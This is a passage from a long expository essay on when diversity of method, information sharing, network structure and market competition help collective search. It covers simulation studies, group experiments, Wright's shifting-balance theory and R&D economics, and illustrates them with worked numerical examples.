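Reijula and Kuorikoski agree that the original ring has no pattern for skill to exploit. In *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022), they added a "stairway", a series of rising values that a team can climb only with the right steps, such as 5 and 12. Top teams won when the team was small and the stairway needed few step sizes. Random teams caught up as they grew, and had a slight advantage when the stairway needed many step sizes. This is largely because a larger random team is more likely to have the right steps. With three steps per member, a random team of three has about a 0.32 chance of including both a 5 and a 12, while a team of ten has a 0.89 chance.

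They also tested an earlier model by Hong and Page, in which each solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions and each method reverses a fixed set of them. In this model random teams had no systematic advantage. Using a method twice undoes it, so a searcher with four methods can reach at most 2⁴ = 16 solutions, however many decisions the problem has. Adding a member with one new method therefore brings only a small share of the possible solutions within reach. In the ring model, variety helps partly because steps can combine to take a searcher much further.

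### Where variety of method helps

Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases, but defends the "baton-passing" behind it, in which one person continues where another is stuck. His claim, which is more modest than the theorem's and more useful, is that this can happen even when people bargain over different values, and that it helps explain gradual improvement.

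Passing a solution from one person to the next helps most on problems with many local peaks, where different methods get stuck in different places. If steady improvement leads to a single peak, one skilled person is enough. The partners also have to be competent, because someone who cannot follow a proof is unlikely to improve it, even with an original method. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study of choices between two options, cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability for estimating a quantity, but ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

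Team members must also recognise an improvement. If the weaker searcher in the ring of eight places wrongly thought place 3 better than place 7, he would take the team from 100 down to 60. The model rules out such mistakes and leaves out the time and effort that talking takes. Conor Mayo-Wilson, in *Comments on “Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes”*, points out that in these models an extra member can never make a team worse, although in reality adding people can.

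He also compares a manager using the models to someone hiring explorers for the American West before Europeans had mapped it. Rugged country calls for varied specialists and gentle country for the best mapmakers, but the person hiring doesn't know which kind it is until the explorers have gone there. The manager also doesn't know how many different methods people really have. The simulated random team draws evenly on every possible method, but people with similar schooling and training may share only a few. A random selection of graduates from one course might have little more variety than its best students.

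This argument applies to a team whose members share a goal and hand over their unfinished work. It supports using a variety of methods, but doesn't by itself give a reason to make the members compete. Rival bakers might keep their half-finished recipes secret from the very person who could improve them. A single firm or ministry could employ the whole team if it could tell whose methods were different and useful. If it couldn't, Hayek's argument about unknown discoverers would be a reason to let outsiders try too, since any of them might have the missing method.

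## When does sharing results help or hurt the search?

The search argument depends on good results spreading, but sharing them can also end the search too early. Suppose ten bakers each try a different bread, and the best after the first month is a decent white. If all ten learn the recipe and switch to it, the baker whose rye tasted poor at first abandons it, even though it would have been excellent by the tenth month.

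### Sixteen boxes and one prize

*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) reduces the problem to an example small enough to calculate exactly. One of sixteen boxes holds a prize, and each of eight searchers may open one box. Before choosing, each searcher privately receives a clue that names a box. The clue has a 0.20 chance of naming the right box and about a 0.053 chance of naming each of the 15 wrong ones. Each clue is right or wrong independently of the others.

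If all the searchers follow their own clues, the formula for independent trials gives the group a chance of 1 − 0.8^8, or 0.832, of finding the prize.

Now suppose they compare clues first. The box named by the most clues is the most likely to hold the prize, with a chance of 0.383, nearly twice the accuracy of one clue. But if all eight searchers open that box, the group's chance is also only 0.383. A coordinator who sees the same eight clues can instead send one searcher to each of the eight most likely boxes, which raises the group's chance to 0.859.

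| Method | Different boxes opened, on average | Chance that any one search is right | Chance that the group finds the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open the pooled favourite | 1.0 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| Coordinator without clues opens eight boxes | 8.0 | 0.063 | 0.500 |
| Each follows a private clue | 6.2 | 0.200 | 0.832 |
| Coordinator opens the eight likeliest boxes | 8.0 | 0.107 | 0.859 |

Pooling does badly because at least one clue always points to the favourite, so somebody would have opened that box anyway. A searcher who ignores his own clue and opens the favourite adds nothing to the group's chance of success, and may leave the right box shut. If just one of the eight does this, the group's chance falls from 0.832 to 0.791. Yet opening the favourite looks sensible to each searcher, since it nearly doubles his own chance of being right. If everyone does it, the average number of correct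 searches rises from 1.6 to 3.1, but all eight searchers are then right or wrong together, and the group needs only one of them to be right.

If the group could search again after a failure, sharing would mainly slow the search. Searchers who all opened the favourite, then the second favourite, and so on, would need seven rounds to do as well as private searchers do in one.

The informed coordinator does best, opening every box that a clue names and sending the remaining searchers, about two on average, to boxes that nobody named. The example therefore doesn't support keeping people ignorant or leaving them uncoordinated. Nakajima concludes that organisations should share the evidence and spread out the searches.

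But the coordinator's lead over the private searchers is small, and it depends on collecting the clues, which Hayek thought a central authority often could not do. With seven of the eight clues, the coordinator's chance would be 0.835, still slightly better than the searchers' 0.832. With only six, it would be 0.807, which is worse.

Coordination helps much more when searchers draw on a common source. Suppose each searcher has a 0.5 chance of repeating one shared clue instead of finding a separate one. Private searching then has a 0.655 chance of success, while a coordinator who knows how common repetition is has a 0.768 chance. If the chance of repeating rises to 0.95, the chance of success falls to 0.262 for private searching and 0.598 for the coordinator.

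Such a coordinator can't just count votes. Suppose the chance of repeating is 0.4, six searchers name one box, and two name another. The box with two clues is more likely to be right, because the six may all be repeating a single wrong clue, while two separate wrong clues would rarely point to the same box.

Following the favourite does less harm when evidence is plentiful. With 1,000 boxes, 500 searchers and clues that are still right one time in five, the right box would receive about 100 clues and a typical wrong box none or one. The favourite would almost certainly be right, so it would hardly matter whether people followed it. Following the favourite is dangerous when clues get weaker as the number of boxes grows. The right box then receives only a couple of clues however large the group is, and one of the many wrong boxes will collect more by luck. Nakajima expects this to happen in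 frontier science and early-stage investing, though the example is not evidence about either.

### Seeing what people do but not why

People often see one another's choices but not the reasons for them. This can produce an information cascade, in which everyone copies earlier choices and ignores their own information. Economists have modelled cascades since 1992.

Suppose a line of bakers must choose between two flours. Each has run a private test that identifies the better flour with probability 0.7, and can see what earlier bakers bought but not their test results. The first baker follows her test. The second follows his, even if it disagrees with her purchase, because the two tests are equally reliable. If both buy the same flour, the third baker buys it too, whatever her own test shows, because one test cannot outweigh two. The fourth baker therefore learns nothing from her purchase,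 so he and everyone after him copy as well.

The first two bakers are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. If they disagree, their purchases cancel out and the next two are in the same position. A long line therefore settles on the worse flour with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.16, and adding more bakers doesn't help. If a hundred bakers had published their tests, most of the tests would almost certainly have favored the better flour. Sharing more can therefore prevent a cascade, as long as people share their evidence as well as their decisions.

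### Scientists who stop testing too soon

In the box example the clues arrive before the search, but researchers get most of their evidence by trying things. A discouraging result that spreads quickly can therefore prevent the trials that would have corrected it. The philosopher Zollman illustrates this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) with four medical researchers who understand an old treatment well but don't know whether a new one is better or worse. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

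Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both trials go slightly against it. Each such result has a 0.4 chance if the treatment is better and a 0.6 chance if it is worse. When the four researchers share the results and update by Bayes's rule, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now prefer the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment by working on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

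Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, running each simulation 10,000 times. In one arrangement the researchers formed a ring, and each saw the results of two neighbours. In another, each researcher saw the whole group's results. The ring settled on the better treatment more often, but the fully connected group was much faster. He also tried every possible network of three to six researchers and found the same trade-off. Four of the five most reliable networks of six had so few links that removing any one of them would have split the group in two.

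This result became influential, but it depends on how hard the problem is. In the original simulations, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each researcher who tried a treatment gave it to 1,000 patients per round. The new treatment therefore helped an average of one more patient per thousand, while chance alone typically changed the number of successes by about 16. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations over a wider range of settings. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent and above.

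The ring's advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring found the better treatment in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12 per cent of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Smaller batches of patients increased the ring's advantage. So restricting communication helped only small groups that had little data and were comparing nearly equal treatments. Nobody knows how many real research fields meet these conditions.

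Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that withholding data is a strange way to fix a shortage of data. A few stubborn researchers who keep testing the unpopular treatment would prevent the same mistake without withholding any results, and so would a rule that a field must collect a certain amount of evidence before dropping a treatment. A related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) supports this view. The ring did better when the simulated researchers seldom tried the option they thought worse, but the fully connected group did better when they tried it often. In both the box example and these models, the group can share everything it knows if some members keep trying different things.

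### Groups on a rugged landscape

Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated groups that could discover new solutions, rather than only choose between two treatments. The problem had many local peaks, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Each searcher copied the best solution among its contacts if that was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change. A fully connected group improved faster at first, but groups whose members were linked only to near neighbours did better in the long run. This was because members of the fully connected group soon all settled on the same peak, which left no variety in their solutions.

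*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found the opposite in experiments with people: groups in which information travelled faster did better. Mason and Watts ran 256 web-based experiments across eight networks. In each experiment, a group of 16 players searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot and could see what their contacts had found.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found that separation had an advantage. They asked 144 people at the University of Montpellier to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus, in groups of six with 72 attempts each. Players started with six ingredients and mixed three at a time. Two of the 56 possible mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient, which opened a separate path to further ones. After three discoveries on either path, a player could go further only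 by combining the third ingredient from one path with the third from the other.

In twelve of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures after each attempt. The other twelve groups began as three separate pairs. From the middle of the game, individual players occasionally visited another pair for three attempts and then returned.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
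| Reached the third ingredient on path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Reached the third ingredient on path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Reached both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. But their members usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group followed one path, and switching to the other soon looked like a step backwards. On average, these groups had stopped improving by about the 35th attempt. All seven partly connected groups that reached both ingredients went on to combine them.

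Five of the partly connected groups failed despite their separation. In three of them, all the pairs happened to choose the same path, so they had nothing to combine. In the other two, the pairs began on different paths, but after the visits everyone moved to the more rewarding one.

The timing of contact can matter as much as the number of contacts. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked people in groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person made 17 attempts. In some groups, members saw one another's routes after every attempt, in some after every third attempt, and in some never.

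| Contact | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 |

The difference between intermittent contact and no contact could be due to chance. The advantage of intermittent contact over isolation was in the average route, which was as good as under constant contact. Groups with intermittent contact therefore kept most of the variety of separate work and still spread their successes.

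Even the person with the best route in the group gained from contact after a period apart. A worse route can contain a correct stretch that the best one lacks, much as a weaker searcher in Hong and Page's model can have the step an expert needs.

The benefit disappeared when the computer saved each player's best route for reuse. Players then explored less, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route in 38 to 39 per cent of trials. People can evidently get stuck by copying their own earlier success as well as someone else's.

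### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their tasks differed. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could move from any place to any other, so a group stuck on a poor peak might still find a better one with a single lucky jump. Derex and Boyd argue that progress along one path made such jumps unrewarding in the remedy game. A player who left a well-developed remedy to start on the other path would score worse for many attempts before doing better. Much technology resembles the remedy game, because inventions build on earlier inventions and often combine several lines of work. A bakery chain pricing its standard loaf is closer to the map, since it can try any price next week.

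Whether sharing helps also depends on how people copy. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups of 100 searchers on landscapes with many peaks. When searchers looked at three contacts and copied the best, sparse networks did better than well-connected ones, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. When they copied the most common solution among the three, provided it beat their own, well-connected networks did better. Under the second rule, few searchers copy a new best solution until several others have adopted it, so the group keeps variety for longer and can use the extra links to spread good solutions.

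This may explain Mason and Watts's result. Their players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared, although nobody knows exactly what rule they followed. The explanation also fits *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), which reports on 16 data science competitions that the researchers organised. Participants adopted only solutions better than their own, and the groups in which information travelled more slowly consistently found better solutions.

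People can also ask their contacts for advice instead of copying them. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025, *Copy or collaborate?*) simulated groups of 16 searchers with different skills. Each skill let a searcher see certain distant solutions. Searchers who copied moved to the position of a more successful contact, while those who collaborated stayed where they were and asked which improvements their contacts could see from there. A group arranged in a line did better than a fully connected one when searchers only copied, but worse when they only collaborated. Collaborators in the fully connected group could draw on more skills without giving up their separate positions.

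In the same simulation, copying raised the average solution but made the group's best solution worse than if everyone had worked alone. Copying is therefore a bigger concern for a research team that needs one design than for a town that wants good bread in every shop. Akçakır and colleagues found that well-connected groups could get both a good best solution and a high average by collaborating first and copying later.

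Their simulation shows that the kind of contact could explain why the experiments conflicted, but not that it did. In a survey of network models, Zollman (2025) concludes that the shape of a network has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe. The experiments with people support the narrower claim that constant contact is most harmful when people adopt the current leader's whole solution and the best solution needs parts that only a neglected line of work can supply.

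### Separate herds

In the 1930s, the American geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a similar balance between separation and contact to explain how a species could leave a local peak and cross a valley of less fit forms to reach a higher one, even though natural selection favours only improvements.

Wright took his answer from livestock breeding. As Ellerman recounts, breeders divide their animals into smaller herds that mostly breed among themselves, and when one herd produces a clearly superior animal, they cross it into the others. The breeder is a single authority running parallel trials. Wright thought that something similar might happen in nature without a breeder, wherever a species is split into partly isolated local populations.

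Small herds matter because chance has more effect in them. If half the copies of a gene in a herd are of one version, that share will typically shift in a generation through luck alone by about 11 percentage points in a herd of ten breeding animals, but by only about one point in a herd of 1,000. Chance can therefore carry a small herd into the valley, and occasionally across it to the slope of a higher peak, which it then climbs through selection. Its descendants migrate and breed with the other herds, and the whole species improves. But if a herd is too small or too isolated, inbreeding can fix harmful genes and the herd may die out. If animals move between herds too often, the herds become alike again.

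Ellerman turns this theory into a general scheme for searching when nobody knows the best approach:

1. Several experiments with a common goal run at the same time.
2. Each is partly sheltered from immediate competition.
3. People compare the results of the different experiments.
4. Successful discoveries migrate from one experiment to the others.

The shelter protects an approach that is still worse than the leader but may overtake it, such as the rye in its first month. By this standard, the textbook market of many small farms growing an identical crop is a poor search, because it has neither variety nor shelter. Ellerman's better examples are rival firms large enough to follow different strategies, research groups that publish their findings, and states in a federation that try different policies. Firms may fall short on the fourth point, since patents can keep a discovery from spreading.

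The common goal also matters when judging how much variety a group has. A town with one rye baker and one pastry cook has variety, but only one trial of each. Similarly, two groups of scientists may hold different theories only because they study different things, and then neither group tests the other's ideas. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), a model of how theories spread among scientists, therefore measures variety among scientists who work on the same phenomena, and also compares what their theories predict.

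The scheme doesn't specify how much contact is best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, found that culture accumulated most at intermediate levels of separation. Very small and isolated groups can lose skills as well as fail to learn new ones. The remedy game left out this danger because its players could look up their earlier discoveries. Farrell and Shalizi reach a similar view of democracy. They want people with different perspectives to argue directly with each other, but think some clustering helps keep them from agreeing too soon.

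Biologists dispute Wright's theory. Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, who founded mathematical population genetics with him, saw no need for a special explanation of how species cross valleys. Ellerman reports that they and many other biologists expected mutation, sexual reproduction, random drift and environmental change to supply enough variety in the population as a whole. If they were right, evolution is weak evidence that dividing a population speeds up its search. Ellerman's scheme could still work for people, who can persist with a poor first loaf because they expect it to improve, whereas a herd enters the valley only by accident. But the evidence for it would then have to come from studies of people, such as the remedy game and the route-finding groups.

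## Does competition produce more trials, and different ones?

The search argument assumes that people who are free to compete will make many trials and that their trials will differ. In economists' models, whether each assumption holds depends largely on what a firm earns when a rival also succeeds.

### When more firms add no trials

Sah and Stiglitz (1987), in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, found conditions under which the total number of research projects in an industry does not depend on the number of firms. Several earlier models allowed each firm only one project, so more firms automatically meant more projects. Sah and Stiglitz let each firm choose how many to run.

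Suppose several bakers sell the same loaf and are looking for a cheaper way to make it. A baker who alone finds one can undercut the others and earn a prize V. If two or more find one, they undercut each other until none of them earns anything extra.

Let q be the chance that a project fails, K the number of projects in the whole town, and k the number that one particular baker runs. She wins the prize if at least one of her own projects works and all her rivals' projects fail, so her expected prize is

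(1 − q^k) × q^(K−k) × V.

If she adds a project, the first factor rises from 1 − q^k to 1 − q^(k+1), which is an increase of q^k(1 − q). Multiplying this by the other two factors gives the value of the extra project:

q^K(1 − q)V.

Her own number of projects, k, has dropped out because the new project pays only if it works and all K existing projects fail, whoever owns them. If one of her existing projects succeeds, the new one is worthless, just as it would be if a rival's project succeeded.

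Suppose the prize is £100,000 and each project costs £500 and has a 0.1 chance of working. The first project adds an expected £10,000, the 29th adds £523, and the 30th adds £471, which is less than it costs. The town therefore runs 29 projects, whether two bakers share them or 29 bakers run one each.

Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, set out what the result requires. The firms sell identical products, start with the same constant cost per unit, and compete on price. The projects are independent, cost the same, and either succeed or fail. Firms keep their successes secret, so rivals can't copy their methods, but a firm can't stop a rival from using a method the rival found on its own.

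A town's only baker may have less reason to try a new method, because its profit would partly replace what she already earns from the old one. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in the 1960s. *Increased Market Concentration Does Not Equal Less Innovation* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, contrasts it with the view, made famous by Joseph Schumpeter, that market power can help innovation. The number of firms also matters to customers. If 29 bakers run one project each, there is a 0.80 chance that at least two succeed and the price of bread falls, whereas one baker running all 29 never has to pass the saving on.

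Without the price war, the total number of projects does depend on the number of firms. Farrell and colleagues consider a cartel whose firms agree on a price and share the market equally but do their research separately. In a town with ten such bakers, the better method saves £10,000 for each baker who finds it, whether or not the others do. The seventh project is worth £531 to a baker and the eighth £478, so each baker runs seven and the town runs 70. A single firm with the whole market would run 29. It would have a 0.95 chance of finding the better method and would use it for all the town's bread, while each of the ten bakers has only a 0.52 chance of finding it and would use it for a tenth of the bread. The cartel runs more than twice as many projects but, on average, makes less of its bread the better way, because one baker's discovery doesn't spread to the others.

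Licensing would change this. Suppose a baker who was the only one to succeed could charge the others the full value of her method, but if two succeeded, competition between them would drive the fee to zero. The total would then again not depend on the number of firms.

Many markets lie between a price war and a cartel. Farrell and colleagues give an example in which firms decide how much to produce, the price depends on total output, and each project has a 1 in 10 chance of cutting unit cost from 10 to 6. The industry's total number of projects rises until there are four firms and then falls. Welfare is highest with six firms, because lower prices make up for higher average costs. Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the ‘Invariance of Market Innovation’*, also disputes Sah and Stiglitz's claim that the strong form of their result holds widely. The safest conclusion from this work is that nobody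 can infer the number of trials from the number of firms.

More projects also don't always mean a better chance of success. Suppose the bakers in the price-war example learn to screen out hopeless ideas, so that each project's chance of working rises from 0.1 to 0.2. They will then run 17 projects instead of 29, but the chance that at least one works will rise from 0.95 to 0.98. Farrell and colleagues show that in this kind of model, better screening can raise or lower the number of projects but always raises the chance of at least one success.

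### A better best result from less effort each

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, projects either work or fail. When results vary in quality, another success can still be useful because it may be better than the last. Bento (2014) built a model of economic growth around this idea in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure: Schumpeter Meets Hayek in a Model of Innovation*. He took both the idea and the title from Hayek's 1968 lecture.

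Bento's 2007 thesis, subtitled *Hayek in a Model of Innovation*, presents an earlier version. In each period, firms pay to introduce new production methods without knowing how good they will be. A firm's new productivity is the previous period's highest productivity multiplied by a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and an upper limit. The most productive firm then takes the whole market by charging a price equal to the second most productive firm's cost.

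With n firms, the best random number averages n/(n + 1) of the limit, or 0.67 of it with two firms and 0.91 with ten. But as firms are added, the runner-up also gets closer to the winner. The winner's profit margin averages 1/n of the price, which is a half with two firms and a tenth with ten. Firms keep entering until the expected profit just covers the cost of a trial.

In the fuller version, firms also choose how much research to do, and more research raises the upper limit on what they may find. When margins get thin enough, each firm does less research. As an invented example, suppose that two firms each face a limit of 100, while ten firms with thinner margins do less research and each face a limit of 80. The average result falls from 50 to 40, but the best one rises from 67 to 73. The industry would be worse off only if the limit fell below about 73. In Bento's model this does not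 happen as long as competition has increased because new methods have become cheaper to introduce, for example through lighter regulation or lower marketing costs.

The 2014 article also reports that antitrust policy lowers an industry's growth, even though competition and growth rise together. The thesis suggests an explanation. In the model, cheap entry brings in more firms, which lowers the winner's profit margin and improves the best result. If something else lowered the margin while a trial cost as much as before, fewer firms would find a trial worth paying for, so the number of trials would fall even though competition, as measured by profit margins, had increased.

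This result comes from one model, and other economists disagree about the policy. *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* (Baker, 2007) argues that antitrust enforcement fosters innovation and that doubts about this are unnecessary. Antitrust also covers very different actions. Breaking up a firm that won its market with a better product lowers the reward for the next winner, while stopping a cartel from shutting out newcomers may make trials cheaper, which could raise growth by Bento's own reasoning.

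The cost of trials may matter more than either side of this dispute suggests. Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2026) studied innovation, profit margins and growth together and found that the rising cost of innovation is the main reason for slow productivity growth. If they are right, an industry could keep all its firms and still make fewer useful discoveries.

Counting firms is a poor way to measure competition. Bento (2016), in *Competition, Innovation, and the Number of Firms*, found that in manufacturing, across countries and over time, barriers to competition are associated with more firms. His explanation is that one firm can sell many products, and that the barriers make it expensive to enter a product market, not to set up a company. Bento's growth model also assumes that each firm's draw is independent. The Mises Institute's *Competition Is a Discovery Procedure*, an essay that otherwise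 praises the model, objects that ten firms may all follow the same technology or respond to the same subsidy. Ten such firms would be close to one trial by the standard of the bakery argument.

### What contests and industries show

Software contests give some direct evidence that extra entrants can lower effort and still improve the best result. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani, in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), studied 9,661 prize contests for programmers. Adding competitors reduced the incentive to make an effort, because each had a smaller chance of winning, but it also made an exceptional solution more likely. The loss of effort was the larger effect when it was fairly clear how to solve the problem. When the problem was highly uncertain, the loss of effort was smaller and more competitors led to better winning entries.

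Whether adding entrants raises the expected winning score depends on how uncertain the scores are. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and that going from five entrants to ten makes everyone slack a little, which lowers the average by 2 points. On average, the best of ten is about 0.38 standard deviations further above the mean than the best of five. The expected winning score therefore rises by 1.8 points if the standard deviation is 10 points, but falls by 0.9 if it is 3.

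This is good evidence for the mechanism, since there are many contests and each has a score. It is weaker evidence about markets, because a contest sponsor has already chosen the problem, fixed the prize and decided how to judge the entries, whereas a firm has to guess what customers want and may lose its own money.

Evidence from whole industries is closer to the question but harder to interpret. In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Philippe Aghion and co-authors used data on about 300 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1970 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents per firm, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profit margins were. As competition increased across industries, innovation per firm first rose and then fell.

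They attribute the rise to firms that are level with each other. If two such firms barely compete, both can make good profits without innovating. If competition is fierce, they earn little until one of them gets ahead, so both try to innovate. The fall comes from industries with a leader and a laggard. A laggard that catches up gets only a share of a fiercely competitive market, so more competition gives it less reason to try. Intense competition also creates more industries of this kind, because level firms work so hard to get ahead.

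Bento objects in his thesis that the model treats competition as the inability of two equally advanced firms to collude, which is not what the data measure. If competition also cut the margins of leaders who innovate, the incentive to escape competition by innovating would disappear. His own explanation of the curve does not require collusion. Both explanations fit the curve, so the curve doesn't show which is right.

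The search argument concerns the best result in the industry, so patents per firm are also the wrong measure for it. The studies that Bento reviews mostly associate competition with better results at that level. Stephen Nickell's 1996 study of 670 British manufacturing firms found faster productivity growth where profit margins were lower. Richard Blundell and co-authors reported in 1999 that British firms with larger market shares innovated more, but that concentrated industries innovated less overall. Mark Dutz and Aydin Hayri found a positive relationship between domestic competition and growth in more than 100 countries. But these are mostly correlations, and an industry can have both low margins and fast growth because its trials cost little. In Bento's model, differences in research productivity produce the opposite pattern, in which industries with less competition grow faster.

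Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Joel Mokyr for work on growth through innovation. Albrecht, in *Contestability matters more than concentration*, argues that antitrust officials should learn from this work to stop treating the number of firms as a measure of competition. He thinks it matters more whether newcomers can challenge existing firms.

### Why rivals choose similar projects

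Even when competition supplies plenty of trials, they may be too alike. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, compared the projects that two competing research teams would choose with the projects that would be best for society. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, whichever team produces it, but each team wants its own result to be the better one because the winner takes the whole reward.

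Call the values of the two teams' results x₁ and x₂. Society receives the larger of them, which can be written as

x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ if the first team wins, otherwise 0).

The first team cannot change its rival's result, so it benefits society only by the margin by which it beats that result. But if it wins, its reward is the full value of its own result. If it produces something worth £60 million when its rival's result is worth £50 million, it collects £60 million but adds only £10 million, because society would have had the other £50 million anyway.

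This excess payment is largest when the rival has also done well, because winning then takes the most from the rival. The team therefore has a reason to choose projects that succeed in the same circumstances as its rival's. If it moved to a different approach, each team would succeed more often when the other had failed. Society gains when either team does this, but the team that moves is not paid for its rival's better chances. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that under these conditions the projects are too highly correlated.

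An example shows how much the reward for a shared success matters. Two firms are looking for a drug worth £100 million. The popular approach has a 0.5 chance of being sound, and the unpopular one has an independent 0.3 chance. Any firm that tries a sound approach succeeds. Society has a 0.50 chance of getting the drug if both firms choose the popular approach, and a 0.65 chance if they choose different ones. The table gives the second firm's expected reward when its rival has taken the popular approach.

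| If both firms succeed | Second firm's reward from the popular approach | From the unpopular approach |
|---|---|---|
| Each receives the full prize | £50 million | £30 million |
| The faster one takes the prize, with even odds | £25 million | £22.5 million |
| A price war leaves both with nothing | £0 | £15 million |

In the race, where the faster firm takes the prize, the second firm stays with the popular approach. Switching would cost it £2.5 million but raise its rival's expected reward by £17.5 million, so society loses the £15 million difference when it stays. In a price war, the firm switches, and its reward for switching is exactly the £15 million that society gains.

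The same conclusion follows from Dasgupta and Maskin's formula for projects that either succeed or fail. Firms choose projects that are too similar whenever a shared success pays something, but this bias shrinks with the shared reward and disappears when that reward is zero. Sah and Stiglitz assumed a price war that leaves no shared reward. Farrell and colleagues point out that the firms in that model have a reason to choose projects that succeed when their rivals' fail. So fierce competition after a discovery can encourage variety, while a race to patent the same discovery can discourage it.

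Letina's *The road not taken* reaches a similar result in a model with many possible research paths. Fiercer competition between firms leads to more variety and less duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. An earlier version of the paper adds that having more firms tends to increase both, or at least reduces neither. A regulator who wanted variety might therefore prefer a few firms that compete hard to many that compete gently, though a merger would still reduce variety somewhat.

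Competition can also give firms too much incentive to try different approaches. Farrell and colleagues consider two research paths that lead to equally good results, where the first firm to succeed on a path can patent it. A firm that expects to succeed on one path has a strong reason to pursue the other too, simply to keep its rival from succeeding there. This adds variety, but society gains nothing from the second success.

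### Why rivals take too much risk

Dasgupta and Maskin also found that winner-takes-all competition often leads firms to take too much risk. Suppose a safe project is equally likely to be worth any amount from £4 million to £5 million, and a bold one any amount from £3 million to £6 million. Both average £4.5 million. If a rival's safe project turns out to be worth £5 million, a firm can win only with a bold one.

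A search that keeps only the best result benefits from some boldness. The better result averages £4.67 million with two safe projects and £4.89 million with one safe and one bold. But the firm that switches to the bold project gains £0.28 million, more than society's £0.22 million, because it takes some wins from its rival. If the rival then switches too, society gains another £0.11 million and the rival gains twice that.

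If a bold project costs £0.2 million more than a safe one, each firm still does better to choose the bold one, whatever the other firm does.

| Bold projects | Average of the better result | After the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | £4.67 million | £4.67 million |
| One | £4.89 million | £4.69 million |
| Two | £5.00 million | £4.60 million |

Society would do best with one bold firm and one safe one, but competition produces two bold firms, which is worse than two safe ones. This result holds only if the bold projects have enough chance of a very good outcome. Dasgupta and Maskin also proved that independent rivals spend too much on improving their average outcome, because each gains by taking a win from the other.

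Dasgupta and Maskin's model fixes the number of teams at two and gives the winner the full value of the discovery to society. Real inventors usually receive much less, which would discourage trials of every kind. Dasgupta and Maskin leave open whether markets spend too much on research overall, because they find that rivals spend too much on raising their average result and on risky projects, but too little on moving away from each other's approaches. They think this last finding is probably the most important, and they apply it to their own profession, writing that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

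### Paying only the first discoverer

Some philosophers of science think the desire to win leads researchers to try different approaches. Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), argued that a community of scientists may do better if its members want credit as well as truth. If they all wanted only to work on the approach most likely to be right, they would all choose the same one. A scientist who wants to be first has a reason to leave a crowded approach for a less promising one with fewer rivals.

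Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), used similar reasoning to defend the custom of giving all the credit to the first discoverer, even though it looks harsh when two people make the same discovery a week apart. A second discovery usually adds little for society, so he thinks a rule that gives it no credit directs scientists better than one that rewards every success.

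The drug example supports them when there are more competitors. Suppose ten laboratories choose between the popular and the unpopular approach, and all those on a sound approach are equally likely to finish first. If all ten choose the popular approach, each has a 0.05 chance of winning the prize. The first laboratory to switch to the unpopular one would have a 0.165 chance. Others follow until seven are on the popular approach and three are on the unpopular one. Each laboratory then has a 0.065 chance, and none would gain by switching. The chance of finding the drug has risen from 0.50 to 0.65. If every success earned the full prize, all ten would stay with the popular approach.

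But suppose there is also a long shot with a 0.05 chance of being sound. Trying it would raise the community's chance of success from 0.65 to about 0.67, but a laboratory that did so would have only about a 0.023 chance of the prize. So no laboratory tries it, even though two could do the work of all ten on the other approaches. Paying only the first discoverer can spread scientists further than the alternatives Kitcher and Strevens consider, as they argue, but it may still not spread them far enough, as Dasgupta and Maskin argue.

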